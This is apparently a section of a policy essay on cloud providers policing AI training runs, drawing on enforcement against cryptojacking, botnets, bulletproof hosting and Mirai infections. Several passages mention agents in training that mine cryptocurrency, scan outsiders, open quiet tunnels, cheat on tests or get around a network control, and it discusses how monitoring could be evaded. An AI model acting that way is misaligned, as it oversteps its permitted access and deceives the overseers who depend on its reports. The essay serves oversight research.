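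Even if Google had picked the 50 machines at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 74 to 93 percent. More importantly, Google could count only the break-ins that somebody had discovered. Owners tend to notice mining because it runs the processor at full capacity and adds thousands of dollars to the bill, but an intruder who quietly copies a database may never be counted. Any tally of misbehaving agents based on providers' alerts would have the same bias, with plenty of mining and very few hard-to-notice network tunnels.

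The report also shows that providers have little time to respond. In some cases, Rosenblatt and a colleague at Google Cloud wrote, attackers downloaded mining software within 22 seconds of breaking in. No provider could phone a customer that fast, so only an automatic block could have stopped the mining before it started.

Providers have a stronger financial reason to stop miners who abuse free accounts than to stop those who hijack customers' accounts. When a miner abuses a free account, the provider bears the whole cost. When a miner hijacks a customer's account, the customer gets the bill, as Neowin's *Google Cloud instances are being hacked to mine crypto* points out. Trend Micro, a security company, says mining on ordinary processors is worthwhile for attackers because the provider or the user pays for the electricity. Providers still have some financial reason to stop hijackers, because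 they may forgive a hijacked customer's bill to keep the account. In 2023 Google also began offering customers of its premium security product up to $1 million toward the cost of mining attacks that its detectors missed.

More recent evidence is thinner. Google Cloud still publishes guidance on mining attacks, which cites the company's threat report for the first half of 2026. According to that guidance, attackers mostly get in through flaws in third-party software, weak or stolen credentials, badly configured systems and stolen identity tokens. The 2021 list was similar, with weak or missing passwords and logins behind 48 percent of the break-ins. AWS was still catching miners who used stolen login details in November 2025. Mining in hijacked accounts continues, but these sources don't establish whether it is more or less common than in 2021.

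### Microsoft's ban and the Parks case

Microsoft banned cryptocurrency mining on its cloud without written approval from December 1, 2022. The ban was in an update to its license terms and went unnoticed until a post for Microsoft's business partners mentioned it (SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft bans cryptocurrency mining on Azure without pre-approval* (2022)). According to Unchained, Microsoft said that mining can disrupt its services and often goes together with fraud, such as unauthorized use of customers' resources.

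A ban on mining only works if the provider notices the mining, and the case of Charles Parks is not encouraging. Between January and August 2021, Parks, a Nebraska man, obtained more than $3.5 million of computing from two cloud providers, paid for none of it, and used it to mine nearly $1 million of cryptocurrency. At the providers' prices, he used roughly $14,000 of computing a day, or about $3.50 for each dollar he mined.

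He opened numerous accounts under different names, company affiliations and email addresses, including some belonging to companies he ran, such as MultiMillionaire LLC. He then persuaded the providers to raise his limits and let him pay later. According to *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, 2024), the providers asked about questionable data usage and his growing unpaid balances, and he deflected the questions. He told one provider that he was building an online training company and wanted to serve 10,000 students at once, but neither the company nor the students existed.

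Federal agents arrested Parks in April 2024, more than two and a half years after the scheme ended. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud that December. In August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison and ordered him to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes-Benz (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*). The prosecutors' statements don't explain how the providers discovered the scheme.

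Parks kept mining for months even though the providers were losing their own money, mining has a recognizable signature, and they suspected something early enough to ask him about it. This was probably because sales teams want new customers whose use is growing fast. They would also welcome an AI developer that suddenly wanted thousands more chips.

The mining detectors that providers sell would hardly have helped, since Parks had no reason to buy a tool that would detect his own mining. Identity checks like Egan and Heim's might have done better. Parks really did own some of the companies, so a provider that looked up their owners could have linked several accounts to him. But identity checks would not have shown that his story about the students was false, because testing it would have required someone to ask to see the website.

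### Cutting off McColo

Enforcement against botnets has a longer history. Criminals control a botnet's infected machines through command servers, which they have to host somewhere. In 2008, many of them used McColo, a hosting company in California. It housed the command servers of six major botnets, which together sent a large part of the world's spam.

McColo was not going to report its own customers, so the companies that connected it to the internet had to act. Researchers gave evidence to the *Washington Post*, and after the newspaper reported on it in November 2008, two of those companies, Hurricane Electric and Global Crossing, cut McColo off. Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust* notes that the nonprofit, which tracks spammers, and others had been warning about McColo for several years. The Saturday after the cutoff, McColo found a reseller that reconnected it through another network,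 Telia. Telia canceled the connection within hours, but the botnets had already resumed sending spam.

Spamhaus immediately saw about 60 percent fewer attempts to deliver spam. Google's *2008* (2009), a review of the year in spam, puts the drop at 70 percent. Other companies' figures ranged from 5 to 90 percent, partly because some counted only spam that had got past their first filters.

By the second half of March 2009, spam had returned to its volume before the McColo shutdown, according to Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009). It had grown by an average of 1.2 percent a day since the start of the year, fast enough to double in about two months. Google thought that spammers might be building sturdier botnets and holding back some of their capacity to avoid drawing attention to a new host. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009), an academic study based on a security company's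 data, also found a full recovery, although 87 percent of the regions that sent spam had sent less for a time.

Spam recovered faster after later shutdowns. It took under a month to recover after the host 3FN went down in 2009, and two days after Real Host did (Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010)). Researchers then shifted their focus from the hosts to the botnets.

The McColo figures also overstate the benefit a little. In Light Blue Touchpaper's *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (2009), the security researcher Richard Clayton examined the incoming email of a British ISP. Much of the spam that disappeared had been easy to block anyway. On some days before the shutdown, the ISP had thrown away 900,000 messages just because they were addressed to people who didn't exist, and afterwards the number was about 50,000 a day. Clayton still considered the shutdown a good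 thing, as it surely was. If spam fell by 65 percent and climbed back steadily over four months, the world was spared about

4 × 0.65 / 2 = 1.3 months

of normal spam, and most of the work consisted of disconnecting one company.

Switching off a training run should have a more lasting effect than this. McColo's botnets recovered because hundreds of thousands of computers were still infected and could still receive new commands. An agent in training normally exists only on the developer's machines, so it stops when they do. The McColo case is a better guide to developers who are determined to train something harmful, because they can take their files elsewhere, as the spammers did.

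### Attack traffic that nobody stopped

McColo's customers had chosen a host that tolerated them. In 2012, researchers at Stratsec, an Australian security company owned by BAE Systems, tested how ordinary cloud providers would respond to attacks launched from the providers' machines. They opened accounts with five common providers, ran up to ten virtual machines at each, and used them to attack their own test servers.

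The attacks in Stratsec's *botCloud* were deliberately obvious. The machines scanned ports, guessed passwords, flooded a web server with traffic, sent well-known malware and tried standard attacks on websites. The researchers used an off-the-shelf intrusion detector on the victim's side to check that the attacks were recognizable. They attacked from the cloud to an outside network, between machines inside one cloud, and from one cloud to another. They ran some attacks for nearly 48 hours without a break, in case the providers reacted only to sustained attacks.

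Over 21 days, no provider cut a connection, slowed the traffic, sent a warning, made a phone call or suspended an account. One provider blocked three common services by default, including SSH, but the researchers got around this by running the same services on different ports. They estimated that someone could set up tens or hundreds of attacking machines for as little as $7.

The providers did poorly, but the test made attacks harder to spot. The traffic was light, under 0.2 megabytes in the published example. The researchers also owned the targets, so no one complained, and Stratsec tested only whether providers would notice an attack unprompted. The test is also old, and AWS and Google have since built detectors that flag scanning and password guessing. But these are largely services for the customer to switch on, which an attacker wouldn't do.

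Researchers could repeat the test very cheaply with today's providers. They could divide the attacks into two groups and send the provider a complaint about only one of them, to measure how much difference outside reports make.

Complaints don't always work either. In an undated report, Spamhaus accused both Amazon and Google of leaving botnet controllers online for weeks despite repeated reports, and said neither gave a relevant answer when it asked why. It suspected weak checks on new customers were to blame, but called this speculation. Spamhaus publishes blocklists and has an interest in providers taking its reports seriously. Still, a delay of weeks would be too long to stop an agent that finishes its attack over a weekend.

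### How internet providers treat infected customers

The best measurements of enforcement come from ISPs. Customers whose computers are infected without their knowledge resemble a developer whose agent misbehaves more than McColo's customers did.

*The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation* (Van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues, 2010) used a spam trap, an internet domain whose email addresses nobody had ever used or published. Anything sent there was almost certainly spam, and most spam at the time came from botnets. Between 2005 and 2008, the trap logged 138 million IP addresses, which the researchers matched to 200 ISPs in 40 countries. Together, these ISPs served most internet customers in those countries.

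Fifty ISPs accounted for more than half of the world's spam-sending addresses. This supports the idea that a government can achieve a lot through a few large companies, which is also the argument for regulating AI through cloud providers.

In the same data, two ISPs of similar size could differ a hundredfold in the number of infected machines, and within the United States and within Germany the differences were at least tenfold. The ISPs faced much the same laws and market, so van Eeten and colleagues concluded that they had considerable freedom in how hard they fought infections. Revenue per customer made no difference. Larger ISPs did slightly better than small ones, contrary to a common belief that they could be careless because no one would dare to block them. Poor performance also tended to persist, with 34 ISPs among the worst 50 in all four years.

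Some ISPs seem to have done little about infected machines. These researchers had earlier found that an ISP with over four million customers was contacting about 1,000 of them a month about infections. If only 1 percent of its customers had infected machines, a low estimate for the time, that was over 40,000 customers.

Cloud providers might vary just as much in how they treat misbehaving agents. If they do, a rule that gives them the right to police training runs without requiring specific measures would protect the public well at one provider and hardly at all at another.

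### Quarantine worked and email did not

*Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) later tested what an ISP should do once it knows that a customer's device is infected with Mirai. Mirai is malware, first seen in 2016, that takes over internet-connected devices such as cameras, storage drives and home routers. The researchers worked with a European ISP that had several million customers, and randomly assigned 123 customers with infected devices to three groups.

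| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quarantined and told why | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Told by email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Told nothing for 14 days | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

The ISP quarantined customers in a "walled garden", which blocked their connection to everything except 41 approved websites, such as banks, webmail and sources of security software. Customers who tried to visit another site saw a page about the infection and how to remove it.

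The emails had no measurable effect. Quarantine helped, although the groups were small and the statistical evidence is only moderately strong (*p* = 0.036 against the group told nothing). Mirai is unusually easy to remove because it disappears when the owner restarts the device, which probably explains much of the recovery among people who were told nothing. Surprisingly, only 5 percent of 97 customers whom the ISP had quarantined earlier were found infected again over the next five months, even though many customers had misunderstood the problem and run antivirus software on their PCs when the infection was in another device.

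The ISP relied on daily reports from the Shadowserver Foundation to find these infections. Shadowserver is a nonprofit that collects evidence of hijacked machines and sends it to the networks concerned. Its reports were useful, but they covered only about a tenth of the infected machines that the researchers could see each day by other means.

The ISP never quarantined its business customers or warned them about this kind of infection. Only 58 percent of their machines were clean after 14 days, and the median infection lasted 198 hours. The lack of quarantine doesn't necessarily explain all of this, because business customers may have restarted their devices less often or owned different ones. But AI developers are business customers too, and CloudPundit's account suggests that cloud providers are similarly lenient with them.

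Çetin and colleagues doubted that quarantine would spread widely, because ISPs have weak incentives to pay for it. Botnets of this type are still around. In October 2025, Microsoft's cloud absorbed an attack of about 15.7 terabits per second from Aisuru, a descendant of Mirai, which used more than 500,000 addresses. Aisuru's attacks can be large enough to also slow the networks they come from. This may give ISPs a better reason to act than they had in 2017, because their own customers now suffer.

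### Hosting for people who expect to be caught

Customers who knowingly break the rules and plan for enforcement can turn to "bulletproof" hosting companies, which knowingly rent machines to criminals and ignore complaints. In May 2018, Dutch and Thai police seized the servers of one such company, MaxiDed, and let researchers study its records. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) uses the company's records of orders, prices and payments from January 2011 to the seizure.

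MaxiDed was a marketplace where 14 merchants offered machines rented from ordinary hosting companies, so it had no network of its own that anyone could cut off. Each listing named the abuses the machine was suited to, such as sending link spam, scanning the internet, or faking the origin of attack traffic. Over the years, the merchants used 394 legitimate hosting companies. For 76 percent of a sample of machines from reputable hosts, public address records did not show that the machine had been passed on to someone else. An honest host often had no easy way to learn who was actually using a machine.

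Machines rented with permission for abuse typically cost only 40 to 54 percent more than similar machines without it. This suggests that the underlying providers weren't shutting down most of the abusive machines, since customers would then presumably have demanded a lower price or moved on. At most 23 percent of the machines in any abuse category went offline early because of complaints.

Customers coped with the remaining risk by renting for shorter periods. Those with the riskiest uses typically rented a machine for 31 days, compared with about 90 for milder uses, and lost a median of six days' use when they lost the machine early. About 19 percent of the machines put to the riskiest uses went down early, about the same share as the others. But their leases were only a third as long, so hosts were probably cutting off the riskiest customers faster per month of use, though not fast enough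 to make the business unworkable.

MaxiDed made only about $280,000 in profit over seven years, before paying any staff, on revenue of $3.4 million. Noroozian and colleagues therefore suggest that even a modest rise in its costs might have put it out of business. The alternative, taking down the whole platform, worked against MaxiDed, but its merchants could sell elsewhere.

This pattern seems to have continued. *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026), published in August by the security company Intel 471, describes how the dominant bulletproof hosts of recent years fell and a larger number of newcomers replaced them. Intel 471 describes the market as more fragmented than before, which means police have more hosts to find.

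### What the successful efforts had in common

Enforcement worked best against people who hadn't meant to do anything wrong. Customers with Mirai infections fixed the problem once the ISP got their attention, and most weren't reinfected. Spammers, Parks and MaxiDed's customers wanted to continue, so they changed their names, hosts or methods.

Four conditions also helped:

- **A clear signature.** Mirai scans the internet in a distinctive way, so outsiders can recognize an infected device with little risk of error. The purpose of a customer's business is much harder to recognize, as Parks demonstrated.
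- **A cost to the provider.** Companies restricted free computing once miners were using it up. ISPs whose customers' infections mainly hurt strangers often did very little.
- **Reports from outside.** The Mirai quarantines depended on Shadowserver, and McColo fell after researchers and a newspaper put pressure on its suppliers. Without any complaints, five cloud providers ignored three weeks of attacks.
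- **A cheap remedy.** A Mirai victim could restart a camera, and the ISP could restore the connection in seconds after a mistake.

These four conditions don't guarantee success. Two providers lost $3.5 million to Parks even though they bore the whole cost. Providers also sometimes act without all four, as McColo's suppliers did when the press took an interest, although they faced no obvious cost of their own. But a provider that meets none of the conditions will rarely act.

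### How agent training compares

Agents in training satisfy these conditions to very different degrees, depending on what they do.

| Behavior | Clear signature? | Cost to the provider? | Reports from outside? | Cheap remedy? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent mines cryptocurrency | Yes, with a known mining pool | Little, as the developer pays for the chips | Unlikely | Yes, block the pool |
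| Agent scans or attacks outsiders | Usually | Some, from complaints and blocklists | Likely if the victim notices | Yes, restrict outbound traffic |
| Agent opens a quiet tunnel | Weak | None at first | Unlikely | Yes, once someone finds it |
| Agent cheats on its tests | None | None | None | No, the developer must fix the scoring |
| Developer trains a harmful model | Weak | Little until it becomes a scandal | Sometimes, from a whistleblower | No, the provider must drop the customer |

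Cloud providers learned to fight cryptocurrency miners who didn't pay. When an AI agent mines on rented chips, its developer still pays the rent, so the provider would lose little by ignoring the mining. But the developer wants the chips for its own work, as the ROME team did, so the provider only has to pass on the alert.

When an agent attacks outsiders, the developer has less at stake and the provider somewhat more. A provider that ignores complaints may have its addresses blocklisted, which causes trouble for its other customers. This pressure is weaker on a hyperscaler, because blocking all of Amazon's cloud is impractical for most companies. Regular reports about agents, like those Shadowserver sends about infected devices, would help providers. Researchers traced agents to Azure addresses in 2026, and their data could be used for such reports.

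People who want providers to police training runs can fairly reply that agents that mine cryptocurrency or scan networks meet most of these conditions, and that these acts are among the most feared. They can add that the developer, like the Mirai customers, usually wants the problem fixed. On this view, the dismal record against spammers and bulletproof hosts is mostly irrelevant.

This reply works well for outside action by agents, with two reservations. The first is that an agent may get around a block even if its developer is cooperating. When ISPs blocked the port that infected machines used to send email, van Eeten and colleagues sometimes saw spam dip and then return to its old level within about a month, because criminals had programmed the machines to switch to the ISP's own mail servers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents found a way around a network control without being programmed to,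 because they were still trying to finish their tasks. Blocking known bad addresses one at a time is therefore unlikely to work well. The Mirai quarantine instead allowed a short list of sites and blocked everything else.

The other reservation is that restarting an agent doesn't fix its behavior, because the tendency is in the weights and training may keep rewarding it. This could be why the ROME team saw violations in run after run. If a provider lifts its restrictions as soon as the developer replies, it may see the same traffic the next day.

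Both problems are reasons to copy the ISP's walled garden more closely. When a provider sees an agent scanning outsiders' systems, it could limit the cluster's outbound traffic to a short list of approved destinations and leave the chips running. The ISP let customers end their own quarantine by filling in a form about what they had fixed, but after two more quarantines within 30 days, they had to ask its staff to release them. If a cloud provider did the same, an honest mistake would delay a developer by only a few minutes, and staff would look into recurring problems.

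A few providers might set this up voluntarily, but the hundredfold differences among ISPs suggest that many would not. Van Eeten and colleagues mention a proposal to make ISPs pay fixed damages when they don't respond promptly to a request to remove a hijacked machine. A similar rule would give cloud providers a financial reason, now missing, to act when an agent harms strangers. It would also intrude fairly little on privacy, because the duty would start with a victim's report and the provider would not have to look inside the run. After the *Cox* decision, US courts are unlikely to create such a duty, so legislators would have to write it and decide how many hours count as prompt.

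## Competition, and where customers would go

Fixed damages would give cloud providers a reason to act against runaway agents, but the largest providers would often be acting against their own competitors. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba all rent computers to AI developers while building their own AI models. Critics of policing fear that it would give these companies access to their rivals' secrets and a respectable excuse to cut off their service. Others worry that policing would achieve little, because reckless developers would move to a provider that doesn't police training runs.

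### Providers that compete with their customers

The best evidence on this conflict of interest is the US Federal Trade Commission's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report based partly on internal documents from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and the company documents end in September 2024. The commission started the study under President Biden, and *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), an article by the law firm Troutman, calls the study's significance under President Trump uncertain.

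By the time of the report, Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google had invested $2.55 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to spend billions of dollars on their investors' clouds. All three investors also develop their own models, and one noted internally that its partner "continues to feel competitive threat from" it.

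A provider has a reason to be lenient with a developer it partly owns. Anthropic's 2023 contract reportedly committed it to spend $4 billion with AWS over five years, or about $15 million a week, so a long suspension would cost Amazon revenue and also reduce the value of its stake in Anthropic. Suspending a developer in which the provider has no stake still costs it rental income, but may help its own model compete. A provider could therefore respond to the same firewall alert by phoning a developer it partly owns and suspending one it doesn't.

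A biased provider could suspend a rival without inventing an accusation. If its detector has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, 10,000 safe training runs will produce about 100 false alarms. The provider could suspend a rival over one of these and quietly drop the others, and the decision would look defensible because the detector did flag the rival's run. No provider is publicly known to have done this, but outsiders would find it hard to detect.

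### What closer monitoring would reveal

Some providers already know a lot about their partners. According to the Federal Trade Commission, at least one could see its partner's customer counts and weekly revenue trends. One document described a partnership as a "crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". Some companies placed engineers inside each other's teams, and one respondent mentioned the risk of providers "cloning" their partners' research.

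Most of this information came through partnership contracts, which ordinary customers haven't signed. But at least one provider also made business decisions using data on how often customers chose its own hosted models over other companies' models. That is a reason to doubt that data collected for safety would stay with the safety team.

How much a competitor could learn depends on what the provider monitors. The provider can already estimate a project's total computing from the chip-hours it bills. At 40 percent utilization, 20,000 H100 chips rented for 90 days would come to about three times the computing used to train GPT-4. Power and network measurements can also suggest that a launch is near, if a cluster's regular training rhythm stops and its chips start serving a model. Domain lookups could show which companies supply the developer's data.

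The developer's methods are harder to infer from outside. The provider might be able to estimate how the developer divides its chips between rollouts and weight updates, but it would need the tasks and scoring rules to copy the training. A competing provider could therefore learn almost all of the developer's methods by inspecting the run, but very little from an ordinary firewall alert.

### How a suspension could hurt a rival

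A suspended developer can't quickly move to another provider. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later. Amazon and Google offer the chips they design only through their own clouds, so a developer that has written software for those chips has to rewrite some of it to leave. The Federal Trade Commission also mentions egress fees, which providers charge for moving data out.

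The new provider also needs spare chips. In late 2023, developers reported waiting months to rent AI chips from major clouds, and one said it was impossible to get them without an existing contract or payment in advance. Conditions have probably changed, but a shortage would make any suspension much more damaging. A developer could lose its lead over a competitor even if the provider lifted a mistaken suspension after two weeks.

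### What the competition authorities have done

European and British regulators had concerns about the cloud market before anyone proposed that providers police agents. In November 2025, the European Commission opened three investigations under the Digital Markets Act, which imposes duties on very large platforms, or "gatekeepers". Two were about AWS and Microsoft's Azure, neither of which had met the law's usual numerical tests, which include user counts. Cloud companies sell mainly through enterprise contracts, so their users are hard to count.

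On December 8, 2026, the European Commission designated AWS and Azure as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, the first cloud services to receive that status. According to the Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, they are the two largest in the EU and have held leading positions for nearly two decades. The Commission also found that their proprietary technical features make it hard for businesses to switch. The companies have six months to comply. The third investigation, into whether the act suits cloud computing, is still open (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*).

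The act's most relevant rule here is a ban on gatekeepers using business customers' non-public data to compete with them. The ban should cover a provider that uses traffic records from a customer's training run to plan its own model, at least if the customer is developing a product for the European market. The act also requires gatekeepers to provide continuous data portability, which would help a wrongly suspended developer leave with its data, but would equally help a developer avoiding a justified investigation.

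Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished its cloud investigation in 2025. DCD's *"Competition is not working well," says UK CMA concluding cloud market investigation* reports that AWS and Microsoft faced further investigations into whether they have "strategic market status", which would let the CMA impose special rules on them. In October 2026, the CMA proposed giving Microsoft that status for its business software, a different market from rented computing. The consultation has closed, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026). Telecompaper's *CMA proposes Strategic Market Status designation for Microsoft* lists software bundling among the areas where the CMA might act.

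These inquiries strengthen the case against giving AWS and Microsoft wide discretion over their customers, but the regulators weren't investigating whether either company had misused its abuse detectors.

### Few customers, but important ones

Heim and colleagues expect their proposals to have only a limited effect on competition. Their scheme covers providers that can support very large AI projects, and customers whose projects cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Nearly all other cloud customers would be unaffected. They say a full analysis of the antitrust concerns is beyond the scope of their paper.

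Their reply is right about the number of customers, but the few developers who can afford such projects are the ones competing with Google, Microsoft and Amazon to build the best models. Wrongly suspending just one could affect the whole market for frontier AI. The reply also doesn't apply to a scheme meant to catch agents like ROME, which was far too small to meet any frontier threshold.

The effect of policing on competition probably depends more on what the provider does than on how many customers the policy covers. Automatic notices to every customer would barely affect competition, while the power to suspend five frontier developers at will could affect it a great deal.

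Heim and colleagues also point out that regulation could make it harder for smaller companies to enter the market and could concentrate power among the hyperscalers. For example, a hypothetical monitoring team costing $5 million a year would take up 0.05 percent of revenue at a provider with annual sales of $10 billion, but 5 percent at one with sales of $100 million. Heim and colleagues suggest making verification tools accessible to all providers, with help from standards agencies and open-source software.

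### Rules for a provider with a conflict of interest

There are several ways to limit the abuse of these powers, and they work better together than separately.

Separate teams would keep the staff who investigate alerts from sharing customers' data with the staff who build models. Companies often promise this separation, but it is hard to maintain when engineers and executives from both sides meet regularly. The promise would be more convincing if the investigators had little to share, for example if they could see a traffic record but no task prompts.

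Fixed triggers would reduce the provider's discretion. A contract might say that if a cluster scans outside systems without permission, the provider will limit its outbound traffic to approved destinations, whoever the customer is. But a developer who knows the exact threshold can stay just below it, so the provider could publish its responses and give the detection thresholds only to an auditor.

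The auditor could then check whether the provider treats its partners and its rivals alike. Suppose each group sets off 40 similar alerts, and the provider restricts 2 of the partners' runs and 12 of the rivals'. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred, so the provider would have to explain it. But this method needs many alerts, so it would reveal little about a provider that treats 500 small customers fairly and then suspends its main competitor once.

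An appeal process is therefore particularly important for large developers. Heim and colleagues want formal rules on when developers can use computing at a large scale, and a process for appeals and corrective action. Appeals would have to be fast, because suspending a 10,000-chip cluster that rents for $600,000 a day wastes $4.2 million in a week. A sensible compromise would be to put the run in a walled garden, like the ISP's, while an independent reviewer examines the developer's logs. The provider would suspend the run during the review only if the walled garden couldn't contain the danger.

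### Who owns the machines

Even perfectly fair policing by cloud providers would miss developers that use their own data centers. Cloud market shares are a poor guide to how much frontier training such policing would miss. Kirkwood puts AWS at about 28 percent of the worldwide cloud market, Azure at 21 percent and Google Cloud at 14 percent, but those figures cover rented infrastructure of every kind, including machines that run websites and databases, and leave out the computers that companies keep for themselves.

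Developers seldom disclose which machines trained a model, so it is hard to estimate reliably what share of training happens in each type of data center. It is easier to say who uses each type.

| Who runs the machines | Examples | What outside policing would involve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer | Google and Meta | No outside provider, so an inspector or regulator would have to do it |
| A hyperscaler | OpenAI with Microsoft; Anthropic with Amazon and Google | An outside provider, but one that owns part of the developer |
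| A neocloud | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX all rent chips this way | An outside provider that usually has no rival frontier model |

The neocloud examples come from *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis. It reports that neoclouds signed deals worth hundreds of billions of dollars with the largest technology companies in a year. The chips in those deals may be for training or for serving finished models.

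In one respect, neoclouds look like the best candidates for an independent safety layer, because most of them aren't trying to build a better model than their customers. But a neocloud that relies on huge contracts with a few customers would be very reluctant to suspend one of them. It may also not know whose agent is on its machines. Microsoft and Amazon rent from neoclouds too, so a developer could have a contract with Microsoft while its agent runs on a neocloud's network. The neocloud would then have the traffic records but might need Microsoft to contact the developer.

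Developers' own data centers are a harder problem. Heim and colleagues want their scheme to cover companies that supply their own computing, perhaps with the regulator inspecting them directly, since no independent provider is involved. A duty that applied only to rented machines would leave out some of the largest developers and give others another reason to build their own data centers.

### How secure the neoclouds are

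Between April and July 2026, Nanos and colleagues tested 25 neoclouds and similar providers on 32 clusters the providers had supplied for testing. They looked for known weaknesses, some more than three years old, and found that many providers did a poor job of isolating customers from one another.

On some systems, one customer could see information about others or read their data. In the worst case, the testers used two accounts of their own to show that one customer could run code on another's machines. Much of the software on that cluster was at least two years out of date. The testers told every provider what they had found, and had evidence that the problems were fixed before they published.

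In one of the failures, a provider had given the testers a dashboard for monitoring chip use and other measurements on their own cluster, but its access key could also retrieve logs and measurements for every other customer, including banks, research institutions and a national intelligence agency. If a policy had made this provider collect more data about training runs, an intruder or a competitor with an account could have stolen more.

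SemiAnalysis rates cloud providers and sells research about them, so it benefits from interest in the subject. Its sample was also not random. But the providers knew that experts were about to test their machines, which makes the results more worrying. Azure, a larger provider, also failed one of the minimum software checks in some environments.

The largest AI developers protect themselves by renting bare-metal clusters and generally giving the neocloud's staff only read access to the neocloud's own systems. This is reasonable, but it means the most capable agents often run where the provider has the least visibility. A small developer is more likely to share machines with other customers, and on a poorly isolated cluster its runaway agent might reach another customer's work without crossing the public internet.

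A neocloud should properly isolate its customers from one another before it tries to judge their agents. This isolation would contain some accidents without anyone having to recognize them, and customers already want it. Nanos and colleagues report that AI companies' security chiefs now take part in negotiations with providers.

### Would strict providers lose customers?

An honest developer would have little financial reason to avoid a provider that occasionally makes mistakes. Consider a 30-day run on 10,000 chips at $2.50 an hour, which costs $18 million in rent. If there is a 1 percent chance of a wrongful one-day suspension, the expected loss in rent is

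0.01 × $600,000 = $6,000.

A competitor offering the same chips for one cent less per chip per hour would save the developer $72,000. That saving would matter more than a suspension, even if the suspension's other costs made it ten times as expensive. Automatic notices would matter even less than a suspension.

Developers may care much more about their secrets and about losing access just before a launch. If they believe that Google or Microsoft will use safety monitoring against them, they may move to a neocloud that monitors less and has weaker security. The conflict of interest is therefore relevant to safety as well as to competition.

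A developer deliberately training something harmful has a stronger reason to leave than an honest customer, who would be suspended only by a rare mistake. Such a developer would look for a lenient provider, much as spammers looked for hosts that tolerated abuse. One strict provider might therefore keep nearly all its honest customers and lose mainly the dangerous ones, which would protect the provider but not the public.

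Heim and colleagues expect the same problem between countries. If only one country adopts strict rules, risky projects may move abroad, where its government can see less of them. They suggest giving access to advanced chips only to countries that join an oversight scheme, though they warn that this could damage the American chip industry.

The closest current evidence comes from the US rule of November 2026 on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. *The Business Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported that month that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas Nvidia chips. If that is accurate, Moonshot doesn't think it can easily replace them.

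This is a forecast from sources who may have wanted to influence the policy. It also concerns an export control, which excludes customers because of where they are headquartered, while a safety rule would let nearly all of them stay. The export control applies to the chips wherever they are, so customers can't avoid it by moving from a data center in Virginia to one in Malaysia. A developer unhappy with one company's voluntary policy would have many more places to go.

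US officials still expect some evasion. According to Stan, the Commerce Department said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions or new license requirements. The effects on where companies rent chips should become clearer after February 17, 2027, when the grace period for existing data centers ends.

### Who would pay, and who could get away

The cost of policing and the ease of avoiding it depend on whether providers act alone, together or under a law.

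| Arrangement | Who bears the cost | Who could escape |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary policing by one provider | That provider, and the customers it wrongly restricts | Anyone willing to change providers |
| Industry standard | Members, with the smallest paying most relative to revenue | Customers of non-members, and developers with their own data centers |
| National legal duty | All covered providers, their customers through higher prices, and taxpayers who fund the regulator | Users of foreign data centers, and developers with their own unless the law includes them |
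| International duty tied to chip sales | As above, plus chip sellers and foreign operators | Users of smuggled chips or of chips from countries outside the scheme |

Voluntary policing is quick to start and easy to correct. It is probably enough for notices, because most developers have no reason to avoid them.

An industry standard would make it harder for customers to find a lenient provider, but competitors who jointly decide which customers to refuse may violate antitrust law. The standard would carry less legal risk if it specified what to detect and how to respond, and left decisions about individual customers to each provider. Large buyers could also use their contracts to require providers to follow the standard, although they would be asking for stricter supervision of themselves.

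Of these arrangements, only a legal duty could bind a provider that profits from leniency. It would also entrench the hyperscalers the most if it required expensive monitoring. A duty to respond quickly to victims' reports, with the same deadline for every provider, would cost small providers much less than a duty to classify every customer's workload.

### Tracking the customers who leave

Providers could measure how many customers leave because of stricter policies by introducing those policies at different times. A few would start limiting outbound traffic from clusters that attack outsiders, while similar providers waited six months. Researchers would then compare how many customers left the providers in each group, and separately count those who had received an alert.

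They would also need to know where those customers went. Providers could compare lists of departed and newly arrived customers using private set intersection, the method Egan and Heim suggested for detecting split training runs, with identity checks to catch customers who change their names. If restricted customers leave no more often than others, the fear of displacement is mostly unfounded. If they leave and soon reappear at laxer providers, voluntary policing is moving the danger to those providers, and the case for a legal duty is much stronger.

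Developers could also tell a regulator in confidence who operated the machines for each of their largest runs, which would show how much training a duty on cloud providers would miss. Providers could let an auditor see every alert and response, along with whether the customer was a partner, a competitor or neither. After several years, the auditor could judge how often providers' commercial interests affect their decisions, which both sides now mostly have to guess.
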